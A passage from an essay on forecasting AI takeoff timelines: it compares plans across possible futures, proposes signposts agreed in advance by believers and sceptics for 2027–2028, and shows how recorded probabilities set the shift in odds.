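| Wait | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Prepare now, expand if signposts appear | 60 | 80 | 10 |

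The third plan scores close to the best in every future, though it is never the best itself. It has the highest average score for anyone who puts the chance of early arrival between 17% and 83%. If these were the real scores, Kokotajlo and someone at the top of Erdil's range could support the same plan, while someone who gave early arrival 5% would prefer to wait. Agreement on probabilities therefore matters less, but it still matters. The choice of futures also matters, because leaving one out as implausible amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

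### Signposts agreed in advance

Tadepalli complains that people's reactions to evidence about AI have been "suspiciously asymmetric". One remedy is for both sides to commit themselves before the evidence arrives:

1. Write down the outcome, its date and the stages leading to it, each with a probability given the earlier ones.
2. State every condition, define it, and give its probability separately.
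3. Estimate the outcome directly as well, list other routes to it, and explain any difference from the multiplied figure.
4. Choose a few signposts due within about two years on which believers and sceptics expect different results.
5. Record both sides' probabilities, the results that would count against each side, and who will judge.

For the AI takeoff narrative, such a list might look like this:

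| Date | Result | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | No SAR, and no substantial slowdown | The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 |
| End of 2027 | AI cannot beat every video game on the Steam store, or cannot control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed | Erdil's predictions for 2027 |
| End of 2028 | AI is more competent than any human expert | Erdil's low probability of an early takeoff and the panel's late dates |
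| One year after SAR | AI still does much worse than top lawyers and doctors | A quick step from AI research to all expert work |

The wording of a signpost can change its result. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about twelve times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different companies and the second measures the gain over older AI rather than over no AI. But a believer could cite one and a sceptic the other, unless they had chosen the measure beforehand.

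The recorded probabilities also determine how far a result should shift the odds between two views. Suppose a believer gave SAR a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gave it 20%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the odds should shift towards the sceptic's view by a factor of 80/35, or about 2.3, because the sceptic gave that result an 80% chance and the believer 35%. If it does arrive, they should shift towards the believer's view by a factor of 65/20, or about 3.3.
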